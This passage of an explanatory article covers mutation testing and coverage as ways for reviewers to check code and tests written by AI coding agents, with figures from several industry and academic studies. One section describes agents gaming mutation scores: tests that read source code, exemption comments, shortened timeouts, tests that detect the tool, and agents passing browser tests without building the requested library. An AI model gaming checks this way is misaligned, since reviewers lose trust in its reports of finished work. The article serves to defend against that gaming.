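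The 19.8% figure depends on the new tests being fair. On 53 tasks, the researchers found tests that required details specific to the developers' patch, and they corrected those tests by hand. Without those tasks, there are still 1,683 rejected patches, or 15% of the original total. Some of the remaining tests may also require behaviour that the developers chose but the issue never asked for, though many of the "solved" patches were probably still wrong.

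The method needs a trusted patch for comparison, but a reviewer can use its second stage by starting from the request instead. A fresh agent session can write versions of the shipping calculator that each break one rule but still pass the existing tests, along with a test that fails on each version. The delivered code already breaks the free-shipping rule in this way, since it passes every test but charges shipping on a 150-euro order. A test of that rule would fail on the current code, and the script would set the test aside for the reviewer.

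### What the loop is like in use

*How I added mutation testing to my loop* (Minudel, 2026) is a practitioner's account of using Stryker on the frontend of a web application. At first, the agent could run Stryker while it worked, but it did so as often as it ran quick checks such as building the project, which slowed the work drastically. Minudel concluded that the agent should run Stryker much less often, ideally only once.

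Minudel then had the agent go through all the survivors, decide which needed a fix, write the fixes and keep a record so that later runs could cover only new changes. This took a few days and used up most of a weekly token budget before a switch to a more economical model. The work also uncovered real bugs. For example, the program silently ignored failed calls to a login service, and a date filter had the wrong limits. As in the Arkis audit, the survivors revealed the bugs indirectly, by prompting a closer look at the code.

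The reviewer should still check a few of the survivors that the agent marked as equivalent, because nobody will write the missing test if the agent was wrong.

Antithesis' *Why we taught agents to break distributed safety properties* (2026) is a vendor's account of its own tool, which tests distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) under simulated crashes and network failures. An agent wrote tests for 13 properties of rqlite, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. One property was that machines cut off from the majority must refuse new data. The agent then tried to break each property with artificial bugs.

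The tests caught an artificial bug for 11 of the 13 properties. Some properties needed several attempts, and Antithesis records whether the faulty code never ran or ran without failing a test. The tests missed the bugs for the other two, though one of those had only one attempt. The tests also found three real bugs in rqlite during the project, but Antithesis doesn't credit the artificial bugs for those finds.

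de Vree (2026), in *Agent-based Test Generation with Large Language Models and Stryker*, tested the value of the feedback more directly. This master's thesis compared agents that could see detailed mutation results with agents that couldn't. It concludes that the results are a useful signal, "but only when scoped correctly". The agent received results for one part of a library's public interface at a time, and project-wide results only at the end. That fits Minudel's experience of being overwhelmed by the report from a full run.

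The thesis also found that the agent wrote stronger tests than TestPilot, an earlier test generator, while using fewer tokens. The agent could also search the code and run tests when it chose, so the improvement can't be attributed to the mutation results alone. The thesis's industrial partner, Info Support, maintains Stryker and therefore has an interest in the findings.

### Raising the score without better tests

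An agent told to reach a certain score can do so without checking the program's behaviour any better. An extreme example is a test that reads the source code:

```python
import inspect

def test_surcharge():
    source = inspect.getsource(shipping_cost)
    assert "if weight > 2:" in source
```

If the tool writes each mutant into the source file, this test kills even the equivalent mutant, `weight >= 2`. This test and the repaired shipping tests would together raise the score from 91% to 100%. So when a test kills a mutant known to be equivalent, the reviewer should find out what the test checks.

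Other tests depend on internal details less obviously. For example, they may require the exact wording of an error message, a particular order of entries in a result or a set number of calls to a helper function. Becker and colleagues treat a test as a likely false alarm if it inspects a program's internals, expects particular calls or requires a fixed order of entries. Such a test can kill many mutants, so the reviewer has to check that the request specifies the detail.

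The agent can also change what the tool counts, for example by adding exemption comments or, with Stryker, by shortening the time limit so that some surviving mutants are counted as timeouts. Otterson adds that a test could in principle detect that the mutation tool is running, from file paths, timing or other signs, and fail for that reason alone.

Otterson raises this only as a possibility and doesn't measure how often it happens. The closest figure is from SWE-ABS, where generated tests were tied to one particular solution on 53 of 500 tasks (10.6%), despite a step meant to prevent this. That happened by accident, whereas the concern about deliberate gaming comes mainly from related behaviour, such as the agents that passed nearly all the browser tests without building the library they had been asked for.

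A reviewer can look for tests like these by rewriting the code without changing its behaviour. For example, the lines that calculate the price before the foreign surcharge could become:

```python
cost = 5 + max(0, weight - 2) * 2
```

The price stays the same at every valid weight, so tests of the behaviour should still pass, but the source-reading test above would fail. If a test fails after a rewrite like this, either the test depends on an internal detail or the rewrite has a mistake.

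### Keeping control of the loop

The reviewer should do the final mutation run, using settings that the agent can't edit. A build server can do this automatically if it takes the settings from the main branch instead of the pull request. It also needs to flag new comments that exempt code from mutation, because those are in the source files, not the settings.

During the loop, the agent should only add tests. Otterson's loop enforces this, so the agent can't raise the score by deleting code or rewriting an old test. If a new test reveals a bug, the agent can propose a fix as a separate change, so that the reviewer can see which requirement led to the fix.

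The reviewer should also work out the most important expected values from the request before the agent starts. The repaired tests for the shipping calculator check two prices and the zero weight. Working from the request would add two more checks: an order of 150 euros ships free, and an address outside the area served is refused. Both would fail on the delivered code before anyone ran a mutation tool.

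It also helps to hide some mutants from the agent, such as the change to `weight > 3` that the repaired shipping tests missed. If the agent's tests kill nearly all the mutants it saw but far fewer hidden ones of the same kind, it has probably written tests for individual mutants and left parts of the rules unchecked.

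## False alarms and running costs

Surviving mutants take machine time to find and human time to judge, and some reveal no problem. A reviewer should know how common these false alarms are before deciding how much of an agent's change to check.

### What counts as a false alarm

Whether a survivor is a false alarm depends on what the reviewer is looking for. There are four possibilities:

| What the survivor shows | Example | As a sign of a weak test | As a sign of omitted work |
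|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the mutant is equivalent | `weight > 2` becomes `weight >= 2` | False alarm | False alarm |
| A detail that isn't worth testing | A log message loses a word | False alarm | False alarm |
| A gap in the tests of correct code | The base price becomes 6 euros | Correct | False alarm |
| Hollow code | A price changes, but no bill uses it | Usually correct | Correct |

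Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The agent's tests for the shipping calculator left eight mutants alive or unreached. Seven of these show real gaps in the tests, so the precision for detecting weak tests is 88%. But none of the eight points to the missing free-shipping rule or the stubbed address check, so the precision for detecting omitted work is zero.

Most research on false alarms measures only whether a mutant could lead to a useful test, so the rates it reports are too optimistic for someone looking for unfinished features.

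### Uncovered lines that need no test

Coverage reports have false alarms too. Some lines reported as uncovered are defensive code for situations that should never occur, such as a branch that handles an unknown country after earlier code has rejected unknown countries. A test might have to break the program deliberately to reach that branch. Other lines come from a code generator, and testing the features that use them is usually better than testing them directly. Lines may also have run in a process that the tool didn't measure.

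The reviewer should check the request before accepting any of these explanations. For example, the line that refuses a weight of zero looks like defensive code, but the shop asked for it. If the project excludes a folder of generated code from its coverage report, the reviewer should also check that the agent hasn't put handwritten code there.

In *Productive Coverage*, Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues (2024) argue that simply showing developers uncovered code is "not reliably actionable", because some of that code isn't worth testing. Their system at Google highlights uncovered code that resembles code developers already test or code that runs often in production. They report that this improved test quality without slowing down coding. However, if an agent adds a feature that resembles nothing else in the project, such a filter might not highlight its untested code.

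### How many survivors are equivalent

Time spent trying to kill equivalent mutants is wasted. *Covering and Uncovering Equivalent Mutants* (Schuler and Zeller, 2012) examined how common they are in seven Java programs. Schuler and Zeller picked 20 mutants from each program that the tests ran but didn't detect, and classed a mutant as non-equivalent only if they could write a test that detected it.

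Of the 140 mutants, 63 (45%) were equivalent. The share ranged from 25% in one program to 70% in another. Judging a mutant took 14 minutes and 28 seconds on average, and the slowest took 130 minutes.

Some kinds of change produced more equivalent mutants than others:

| Change | Mutants judged | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A number replaced | 78 | 56% |
| A call to another method left out | 43 | 30% |
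| A condition reversed | 12 | 17% |
| An arithmetic operator replaced | 7 | 57% |

The last two groups are small, but a reviewer short of time could reasonably start with omitted calls and reversed conditions. These mutants also reveal more about omissions, because they show whether the tests would fail if a whole step were missing.

As tests improve, equivalent mutants make up a larger share of the survivors, because better tests can kill only the others. In the shipping example, the one equivalent mutant was one of eight survivors at first, one of three after the tests checked exact prices, and the only one at the end. An agent's weak tests may therefore leave a lower share of equivalent survivors than the 45% that Schuler and Zeller found.

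Other studies report much lower rates because their totals include killed mutants, which nobody has to read. On that basis, Schuler and Zeller's own rate is 7.4%. Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) estimate a median of 2.97% per project for mutants made by Major, a Java tool. Foster and colleagues give 10% to 15% as typical for tools that follow fixed rules.

The rate for a single project is also uncertain when the sample is small. *The Impact of Equivalent Mutants* (Grün, Schuler and Zeller, 2009), an earlier pilot study, found that 8 of 20 sampled mutants in the program Jaxen were equivalent. The later study found 10 of 20 in the same program.

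Coverage can help a reviewer decide which surviving mutants to read first. A mutant that changes which lines run, or how often they run, is more likely to be non-equivalent, even if every test passes. Schuler and Zeller found that 75% of the mutants this rule selected were non-equivalent (precision), but that it selected only 56% of all non-equivalent mutants (recall). The rule is therefore useful for ordering the list, but as a filter it would miss too many non-equivalent mutants.

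### Why no tool can recognize every equivalent mutant

Equivalence is undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer for every mutant. A short function shows why:

```python
def f():
    run(p)
    return 5    # the mutant returns 6
```

Here, `p` can be any program that needs no input. If `p` stops, the original returns 5 and the mutant returns 6, so they aren't equivalent. If `p` runs forever, neither version reaches its last line, so they behave identically. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible, so a perfect checker can't exist.

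Tools can still detect many specific cases. In Java, for example, the size of a collection is never negative, so changing `size() == 0` to `size() <= 0` makes no difference.

A reviewer can prove that a mutant isn't equivalent with one test that fails on it, but proving equivalence requires an argument about every possible input. This may be why some of Schuler and Zeller's cases took so long.

### How Google filters mutants

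Google's developers initially judged that 85% of the mutants they saw were unproductive, meaning that they were equivalent to the original code or that tests to kill them wouldn't improve the test suite. One such mutant changed the initial capacity of a Java list from 64 to 16. A test could detect this change, but it would then fail whenever someone adjusted the capacity for a good reason.

Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, describe the system that Google built in response. For each code change that a developer sends for review, it works as follows:

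1. Find the changed lines that the tests run.
2. Remove code that matches any of more than a hundred suppression rules.
3. Create at most one mutant on each remaining line and run the relevant tests.
4. Pick survivors at random, up to seven times the number of files in the change.
5. Show them to the author and the reviewers, who can click "Please fix" or "Not useful".

To measure the effect, Petrović and colleagues counted the mutants that different methods would create for 5,000 code changes:

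| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible mutant | 460 | 820 | 1,734 |
| One per covered line | 31 | 77 | 138 |
| One per covered line, with suppression rules | 3 | 7 | 19 |

The share of mutants that developers found useful rose from 15% to about 80% after Google introduced rules for log messages, time settings and configuration flags. Later rules raised it to 89%. Across the dataset, which excludes the earliest period, the share was 82%.

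These percentages cover only mutants that someone rated. Google's system showed developers about 2.1 million mutants but received feedback on 66,798 (3.2%), and the developers who gave feedback may not be typical. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* explains that projects also choose whether to use the system. The ratings measure whether a mutant seemed worth a test, not whether it led anyone to a bug or a missing feature.

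The suppression rules suit Google's code and its developers' habits. Some could hide omissions in an agent's work:

| What Google leaves out | Google's reason | When it could hide an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Log messages | Developers rarely test them | The request was for an audit log |
| Waiting times and deadlines | Tests usually replace the clock with a fake one | The request set a delay between retries |
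| Switches between an old and a new version of a feature | Both versions should work | The agent left the new version switched off |
| Lookups of stored results | Without them, the program is only slower | The request was to make it faster |
| The condition of an `if` block that no test enters | Coverage already shows the gap | The reviewer skipped the coverage check |

Under the last rule, Google's system wouldn't show the change from `weight <= 0` to `weight < 0` in the shipping calculator until a test ran the line that rejects the weight. This is sensible if the reviewer reads the coverage report first, because a single test with a weight of zero would both cover that line and catch the change.

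The limit on mutants shown would rarely matter, since the median change has only two surviving mutants. When a change exceeds the limit, choosing which mutants to show at random could leave out the only survivor in a hollow function. A reviewer who has to shorten the list should keep at least one survivor per function.

Google's experience is also a reason not to require an agent to kill every mutant. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing* (2018), an earlier paper based on 1.9 million sets of changes, concludes that killing all killable mutants is "neither practical nor desirable".

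### Mutants written by a language model

Another way to reduce false alarms is to create fewer but better mutants. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) compared mutants that language models wrote for 542 short Python problems with mutants made by mutmut.

Each problem came with a correct solution and a few basic tests, on average 7.7 per problem in one benchmark and 3 in the other. The researchers gave the model all three and asked for a subtle bug that would pass the tests. They then ran the passing mutants against a much larger test suite that the model hadn't seen. They counted a mutant that failed there as a verified fault, because it changed the program's behaviour in a way that the basic tests had missed.

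The best of the five models was Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results for both benchmarks together are:

| | Gemini, shown the tests | Gemini, not shown the tests | mutmut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants created | 542 | 542 | 6,268 |
| Passed the basic tests | 508 | 128 | 697 |
| Verified faults | 443 | 107 | 321 |
| Verified faults as a share of all mutants | 82% | 20% | 5% |
| Verified faults as a share of survivors | 87% | 84% | 46% |

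The gap between 82% and 5% overstates the benefit, because reviewers don't have to read mutants that fail the basic tests. Among the mutants that pass, the gap is 87% to 46%. Showing Gemini the tests hardly changed this share, but it produced about four times as many verified faults from the same number of attempts.

A survivor that also passed the larger suite wasn't necessarily equivalent. One of the researchers examined the 65 such mutants from Gemini by hand and judged that 9 were equivalent, 49 were real faults that the larger suite had missed, and 7 depended on an ambiguity in the problem. If those judgments are right, only about 2% of all Gemini's survivors were equivalent. Nobody checked the 376 such mutants from mutmut, so the study doesn't show how the two methods compare on equivalence.

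Results for other models and tasks are worse. The weakest model in the study, GPT 4.1 Mini, produced verified faults in only 32% of its attempts on one benchmark, even with the tests. At Meta, 25% of the ACH mutants that built and passed the existing tests were identical to the original code. That system used an older model and prompted it to put a privacy fault in every method of a class, including methods that may have been unrelated to privacy.

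Mutants written by a model may also fail to compile. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods of generating mutants with a model on Java code. Between 10% and 22% of the mutants failed to compile, and between 4% and 14% were duplicates of the original code or of another mutant. The researchers assumed that equivalent mutants were rare enough to ignore, so their results don't show how common those are.

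Rule-based mutants are quicker to create, but a model can take less time per verified fault. Kiele and colleagues found that GPT 5.1 Codex Mini took 37 seconds per verified fault on one benchmark and 23 on the other, while the rule-based tool mutmut took 54 and 42. The comparison leaves out the price of using the model, for which the study reports only tokens (the units of text by which providers charge).

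Gemini's time advantage over mutmut could be larger in a project with slow tests. mutmut created about 20 mutants for each verified fault, while Gemini needed about 1.2 when it could see the tests. If each mutant took 5 seconds to test, testing would take 98 seconds per fault for mutmut and 6 for Gemini. But a real project also has more code for the model to read, and no larger test suite to confirm which surviving mutants are real faults.

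A rule-based tool mutates every line it can, so it is better for finding which parts of an agent's change have weak tests. A model that writes one mutant per function finds one gap and may miss others, but a reviewer will probably waste less time on its findings.

### The cost of a run

The cost of a mutation run is mostly a matter of multiplication. Suppose an agent's change produces 300 mutants, the whole test suite takes 2 minutes, and the tests relevant to any one mutant take 5 seconds. If 90 mutants survive and the reviewer needs 5 minutes for each, the times are:

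| Task | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Run the whole suite on every mutant | 300 × 2 minutes | 10 hours |
| Run only the relevant tests | 300 × 5 seconds | 25 minutes |
| Run the relevant tests on eight workers | 25 minutes ÷ 8 | About 3 minutes |
| Judge the survivors | 90 × 5 minutes | 7.5 hours |
| Part of that spent on false alarms, if they make up 40% | 36 × 5 minutes | 3 hours |

The calculation assumes that killed mutants take as long to test as surviving ones. Most tools stop testing a mutant once one test fails, so the machine time is usually shorter.

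Once the tool runs only the relevant tests, the reviewer's time costs far more than the machine's. Schuler and Zeller took almost 15 minutes per mutant on average, and at that rate judging all 90 would take nearly 22 hours. Their task was harder than a reviewer's, because they had to decide whether each mutant behaved the same as the original code, which they hadn't written. A reviewer can often stop as soon as they see that a surviving mutant points to a question about the request.

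False alarms would waste more than six of the 7.5 hours at Google's initial rate of 85%, but about 50 minutes at its later rate of 11%.

The reading time per omission is harder to estimate, but it could be high. If only two of the 90 survivors led the reviewer to hollow code, each discovery would take 3 hours and 45 minutes of reading. Reading the coverage report and emptying whole functions both take less time, so it makes sense to do them first.

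### Ways to reduce the cost

Mutating only the lines the agent changed usually saves the most time. If the whole project had 10,000 mutants, running just 5 seconds of tests for each would take almost 14 hours.

**Test selection.** Running only the relevant tests is safe if the tool records which tests reach each line. If a person chooses the tests by folder or name, the selection may leave out a test that would have killed the mutant, causing a false alarm. Trail of Bits suggests running a quick selection first, then the full suite on the survivors. With the figures above, if 90 mutants survived the first phase, the two phases would take 25 minutes and 3 hours on one worker, or about 26 minutes in total on eight.

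A random sample of 100 of the 300 mutants would usually estimate the mutation score to within about 7 percentage points, but it would miss about two thirds of the survivors, perhaps including the one that matters. Taking one or two mutants from every function is better for finding omissions than sampling from the whole change. Google similarly limits mutants to one per line.

Some tools, such as Trail of Bits' *mewt*, which supports Solidity, Rust, Go and other languages, save each mutant's result in a database, so a user can pause a long run and resume it later. After an agent adds tests, the reviewer needs to rerun only the surviving mutants, which takes 7.5 minutes in the example instead of 25. If the agent has also changed the code or edited existing tests, the old results may be wrong and the reviewer should rerun all the mutants.

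To save time, slither-mutate tries drastic changes to a line first and skips the subtle ones if a drastic one survives, while mewt lets the user leave out subtle mutants altogether. In the shipping code, one surviving mutant that deletes the charge for extra kilograms could replace two that alter the calculation. The drawback of leaving out subtle mutants is that tests may notice when a line is deleted but still miss a wrong number in it.

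None of these methods makes slow tests faster. Trail of Bits gives the example of a 5-minute test suite, which would take 83 hours to run on 1,000 mutants.

### Using a language model to sort the survivors

A language model can read the surviving mutants first and pass on only the ones that seem to matter. Trail of Bits, which makes the tool, claims that an agent working from filtered results delivers "80% of the insights for 1% of the manual work", but its article includes no measurements to support this.

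Meta's ACH asks a model, Llama 3.1 70B, whether two versions of a class always do the same thing. Foster and colleagues compared the model's answers with their own judgments of 381 mutants, counting "unsure" as "equivalent". Precision here is the share of mutants marked as equivalent that were equivalent.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| With identical copies counted as well | 0.90 | 0.69 |
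| With comments removed before the comparison | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary text comparison, not the model. Many of the mutants were identical to the original or differed only in a comment, such as one describing a bug that the code didn't contain. Only 10 of the 381 took the human assessor noticeably longer to judge. Mutants made by fixed rules change the code itself, so the figures for the model alone are a better guide to how well the model would judge those mutants.

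Suppose the 36 false alarms in the cost example are all equivalent mutants. A detector with a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.47 would dismiss about 21 of the 90 survivors and save the reviewer 1 hour and 45 minutes. But four or five of those 21 would point to real gaps in the tests.

When ACH makes a wrong dismissal, Meta loses one possible test. For someone checking an agent's work, a wrong dismissal could hide the only sign that a feature is unfinished, so the time saved may not be worth the risk unless someone checks the dismissals.

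The sorting rules can be riskier than the model's mistakes. Trail of Bits' *genotoxic* is a set of instructions for an agent to sort survivors using a map of which functions call which. A survivor counts as a false positive if nothing calls the function that contains it, or if only tests do. This is reasonable for deciding whether the program needs another test, but a feature that an agent wrote and never connected would leave the same evidence. If the shop's checkout never called `shipping_cost`, an agent following these rules would dismiss every survivor in that function.

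The same instructions say that unused code "should be removed" and tell the agent to flag it for cleanup. When an agent wrote the change, the reviewer should see unused functions in a separate list before anyone deletes them, because the request may require the program to use them.

Another of *genotoxic*'s rules is more helpful for finding weak tests. It gives a function the highest confidence if the function has a surviving mutant and one of its tests still passes after a statement is removed from that test, because two different checks have found a problem there.

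A reviewer can reduce the risk of wrong dismissals by asking the model for evidence with each label:

```
For each survivor, choose one label:

gap          Give an input and the result that the request requires.
equivalent   Explain why no input can change the result.
unimportant  Explain why the request does not depend on this detail.
unused       List the function separately. Do not dismiss it.

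If you are unsure, leave the survivor for the reviewer.
```

A script can check the first label by running the suggested input on the original and the mutant. If the results differ, the mutant isn't equivalent. The second and third labels need human judgment, but the reviewer can check just a random sample. If the model dismissed 36 survivors, reading 10 of them would take about 50 minutes. If 9 of the 36 dismissals were wrong, the sample would include at least one wrong dismissal about 97% of the time. If only 4 were wrong, the chance would be about 75%.

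## How well the scores predict finding real bugs

Repairing the shipping tests raised their mutation score from 27% to 91% and clearly improved them, but this doesn't show that test suites with higher scores usually find more real bugs. Researchers have disagreed about this for years, first for tests written by people and more recently for tests written by language models.

Most of the evidence consists of correlations. A correlation is 1 when two quantities rise together perfectly, 0 when neither helps to predict the other, and negative when one falls as the other rises. Pearson's r measures how closely the data fit a straight line, and Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. Several of these researchers call values below 0.4 weak, 0.4 to 0.7 moderate, and 0.7 to 0.9 strong.

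### Coverage and the number of tests

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes studied five large Java projects. They picked tests at random from each project's own suite to build 31,000 smaller suites: 1,000 with 3 tests, 1,000 with 10, 1,000 with 30 and so on. They then measured each suite's coverage and counted the mutants it killed, using PIT.

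When the researchers ignored the number of tests, suites with higher coverage also had higher raw mutation scores, with tau between 0.79 and 0.95. But a larger suite tends to run more lines and kill more mutants because it contains more tests, so they also compared suites of equal size, and the correlation always fell. For Joda Time, a date and time library, it dropped from at least 0.80 to almost zero, and for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

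Among test suites of the same size, coverage generally correlated only weakly with the normalized score, which counts only mutants on lines that the tests run. Coverage was therefore a poor predictor of how well a suite checked the lines it ran. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but shouldn't be a target.

They suggested that the mutation score might be a good substitute, but their experiment couldn't test this because it used mutants in place of real bugs. They also treated every mutant that a project's full suite missed as equivalent, which removed up to 35% of the mutants.

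*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), presented at the same conference, was more favourable to coverage. It compared suites from many projects instead of many suites for one project, and found that statement coverage predicted the share of killed mutants better than branch or path coverage did. The paper's reason for this design is that developers seldom compare suites. Like reviewers, they usually have one suite and want to know whether it is good enough.

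### Real faults that mutants resemble

Just, Jalali and colleagues studied 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs (*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, 2014). For each fault, they took the existing tests and added one that exposed the fault, as a developer would after a bug report. They checked whether the new test also killed any mutants that the older tests had missed. If it did, they considered the fault coupled to those mutants.

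This was true of 73% of the faults. Some faults had more than one test that exposed them, so there were 480 comparisons in total. The new test raised the mutation score in 75% of the comparisons but raised statement coverage in only 46%, so the mutation score can rise when a test suite improves even if statement coverage doesn't.

The improvement was often small, though. When the new test didn't raise coverage, it killed two more mutants on average, and in about 40% of those cases it killed none. If an agent's change had 300 mutants, adding a test that exposes a real bug might raise the score by less than a percentage point. A reviewer would hardly notice such a small rise in the score, but could notice the two mutants in a list of survivors.

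For 95 faults, the new tests killed no additional mutants. Just and colleagues examined each of these by hand:

- **Existing rules were too narrow (25 faults).** For example, a programmer had swapped two arguments of the same type, or called `indexOf` (which finds the first match in a text) instead of `lastIndexOf`.
- **A new rule would have helped (7 faults).** In one case, a programmer had forgotten to call a function that makes text safe to include in a web page.
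- **No obvious rule would have helped (63 faults).** Nearly half of these were in Commons Math, a library of mathematical functions.

The 73% figure is probably too high for someone looking for omissions, because the researchers made their mutants from the corrected programs. A reviewer has only the possibly faulty version, which may lack the code those mutants change.

Just and colleagues also used three test generators to create 35,141 suites, which together exposed 198 of the faults. Suites that exposed a fault tended to have higher mutation scores than suites that missed it, even when counting only mutants that both suites reached. The mutation score predicted whether a suite would expose a fault better than statement coverage did.

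### The dispute over suite size

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) got a less encouraging result in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, using 231 Java faults of the same kind. For each fault, they pooled developers' tests with generated tests and drew thousands of random suites from the pool. Mutation scores correlated moderately to strongly with fault detection when the suites varied in size, but weakly or negligibly when the size was fixed. The researchers found the same pattern in four C programs.

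They also found that the suites with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more faults than random suites of the same size. Killing nearly all the mutants may therefore have a real benefit, even though the correlation across all suites is weak.

*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that fixing the size of random suites is a flawed method. Developers write tests for a new feature, a reported bug or an uncovered line, so the number of tests depends on what they are trying to check. They don't decide to write 30 tests and then choose them at random.

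There is also a statistical problem. A suite either detects a particular fault or it doesn't, and the correlation between a yes-or-no result and a score can't reach 1. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest possible value is:

maximum r = exp(−z² ÷ 2) ÷ √(2π × p × (1 − p))

p is the share of suites that detect the fault, and z is the value that a share p of a standard normal distribution exceeds. The maximum is about 0.80 when half the suites detect the fault, and about 0.58 when 90% or 10% do.

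For example, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool exposed one fault in the Closure Compiler. A random suite with 10% of the tests has about a 91% chance (1 − 0.9²³) of including at least one of those 23. Detection therefore varies little between suites of that size, and its correlation with mutation score can't exceed 0.56. At the same relative size, the maximum correlation was below 0.1 for 15% of the 231 faults.

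The low correlations at a fixed size are therefore weak evidence that the scores are useless, but the criticism doesn't show that a high score makes a particular suite trustworthy.

### The same question for language models

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeats the work of Inozemtseva and Holmes and of Papadakis and colleagues with tests written by language models. It uses 318 faulty methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects. Each method has a corrected version and at least one developer-written test that exposes the bug.

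The study covered 11 models from six companies, including Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Two could run with or without step-by-step reasoning, so there were 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote two test suites for every method, one from the faulty version and one from the corrected version, for a total of 8,268 suites containing 101,123 tests.

The prompt contained the method's code and some of the surrounding class, such as its fields and other methods. A suite counted as detecting the bug if at least one test passed on the corrected version and failed on the faulty one.

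The researchers then looked at the correlations in three ways:

- **Combined:** they drew random groups of 100 methods with their suites, calculated the average score and the share of bugs detected in each group, and pooled the groups from all the models.
- **Within one model:** they did the same for each model setting separately.
- **Between models:** they reduced each setting to a single set of averages and compared the 13 settings.

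The table shows Pearson's r between each score and the share of bugs detected, for suites written from the corrected code:

| Score | Combined | Within one model | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.368 | Usually below 0.2 | 0.617 |
| Branch coverage | 0.385 | Usually below 0.2 | 0.861 |
| Modified condition coverage | 0.379 | Usually below 0.2 | 0.573 |
| Raw mutation score | 0.475 | Weak | 0.863 |
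| Normalized mutation score | 0.511 | Weak | 0.493 (not significant) |

Modified condition coverage is a stricter measure that also considers the separate parts of a compound condition, such as `a && b`.

Models whose tests, on average, covered more branches or killed more mutants also tended to detect more bugs. The correlation held when the researchers kept only 10 tests from each suite (r = 0.858 for branch coverage and 0.833 for the raw mutation score). Unlike the earlier studies, they found little sign that the number of tests explained the results. They suggest that models write more tests for methods with more behaviour to check, whereas the earlier researchers chose the suite sizes themselves.

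Statement and decision (branch) coverage were also less interchangeable for the language models' tests. Their Pearson correlation was 0.753, compared with 0.99 in Inozemtseva and Holmes's 2014 study. This is a reason to measure both on an agent's change.

### Comparing models and judging one suite

If the code is correct, average branch coverage or the raw mutation score is a reasonable way to compare models for writing tests. Neither score is much help in predicting which of one model's test suites will catch a bug. A correlation of 0.2 means the score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in bug detection, compared with about 74% for a correlation of 0.861.

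The two results are compatible. Suppose model A usually tests unusual inputs and model B rarely does. Over hundreds of methods, A will have higher scores and catch more bugs. But for any one method, A's suite might cover every branch and miss the bug, or cover half the branches and happen to include the input that triggers it. Averaging over many methods removes this luck, but a reviewer of a single change can't average.

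The low within-model correlations should apply to single suites too, even though each group contains 100 suites. Grouping suites at random doesn't strengthen the underlying correlation, because it smooths the score and the detection rate to the same degree. The statistical ceiling described by Chen and colleagues probably isn't the main reason the correlations are low, since it would be about 0.58 even for a model that detected only 10% of the bugs.

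The study's within-model comparison mixes suites for different methods, and some methods have bugs that are much harder to find. The study doesn't compare several suites that one model wrote for the same method. A higher score might be a better guide in that case, for example when an agent offers two versions of its tests for the same feature.

The strong correlations between models are uncertain because they rest on 13 data points, and four of those points come from two models, each tested with reasoning on and off. With 13 points, a measured correlation of 0.861 is consistent with a true value from about 0.59 to 0.96.

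The correlations also depend on how the researchers combined the methods' scores. When they added up all the branches and mutants instead of averaging the percentages for each method, r fell to 0.542 for branch coverage and 0.622 for the raw mutation score. Tools usually report this kind of total on a pull request, in which one large function can outweigh several small ones.

### When the model starts from faulty code

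All the results so far come from tests that a model wrote after reading correct code, but an agent testing its own new feature may be reading incorrect code.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the coverage analysis with the suites written from the faulty versions. Coverage correlated weakly with bug detection in all three views, including the comparison between models, though the paper doesn't give the individual values. The results give little support for the idea that higher coverage makes a test more likely to find the bug by chance.

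One of their examples shows why. The method `StringUtils.equals`, from the Apache Commons Lang library, should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents, even if Java stores them in different types of object, such as `String` and `StringBuilder`. The faulty version used Java's ordinary comparison for a `String`, which returns false if the other object is not a `String`.

The researchers gave the same model each version with the same prompt template. It wrote these two checks:

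```java
// From the correct version
assertTrue(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));

// From the faulty version
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

The model's test uses exactly the input that exposes the bug, but it asserts the faulty result as the expected one. The test therefore passes on the faulty code and would fail once someone fixed the bug. It also runs the faulty line, so it adds to coverage just as a correct test would. It would even kill a mutant that made the method return true for this input, although true is the right answer.

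A reviewer could spot the mistake by reading the assertion that "abc" and "abc" are different, but neither score would give them a reason to look at it.

### Why mutation testing excludes the test that finds the bug

Zhao and colleagues didn't calculate mutation scores for the suites written from faulty code, because every test must pass before a mutation run, and tests that expose the bug fail on the faulty code. If those tests were removed, the score would describe only the tests that missed the bug.

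The shipping calculator shows the effect. Suppose a reviewer adds this test to the repaired suite, using an address that the shop doesn't serve:

```python
def test_address_outside_area():
    assert is_deliverable("1 Far Away Road") is False
```

The test fails because the agent's address check is a stub that accepts everything. None of the other tests caught this. But the mutation tool won't start until the reviewer removes or skips the failing test, and the suite then kills 10 of the 11 mutants, as before. The score is therefore 91% whether or not the suite found the stub.

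The reviewer should therefore check each failing test against the request before running a mutation tool. If the code is wrong, the agent can fix it, and the reviewer can then measure the whole suite, including that test.

This also limits what a high score can mean when an agent wrote both the code and the tests. An agent normally keeps working until its tests pass, so the finished suite contains no test that exposes a bug in the current code. The score can show how well the suite would detect later changes, but not whether the original code was correct.

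### What a reviewer can still use

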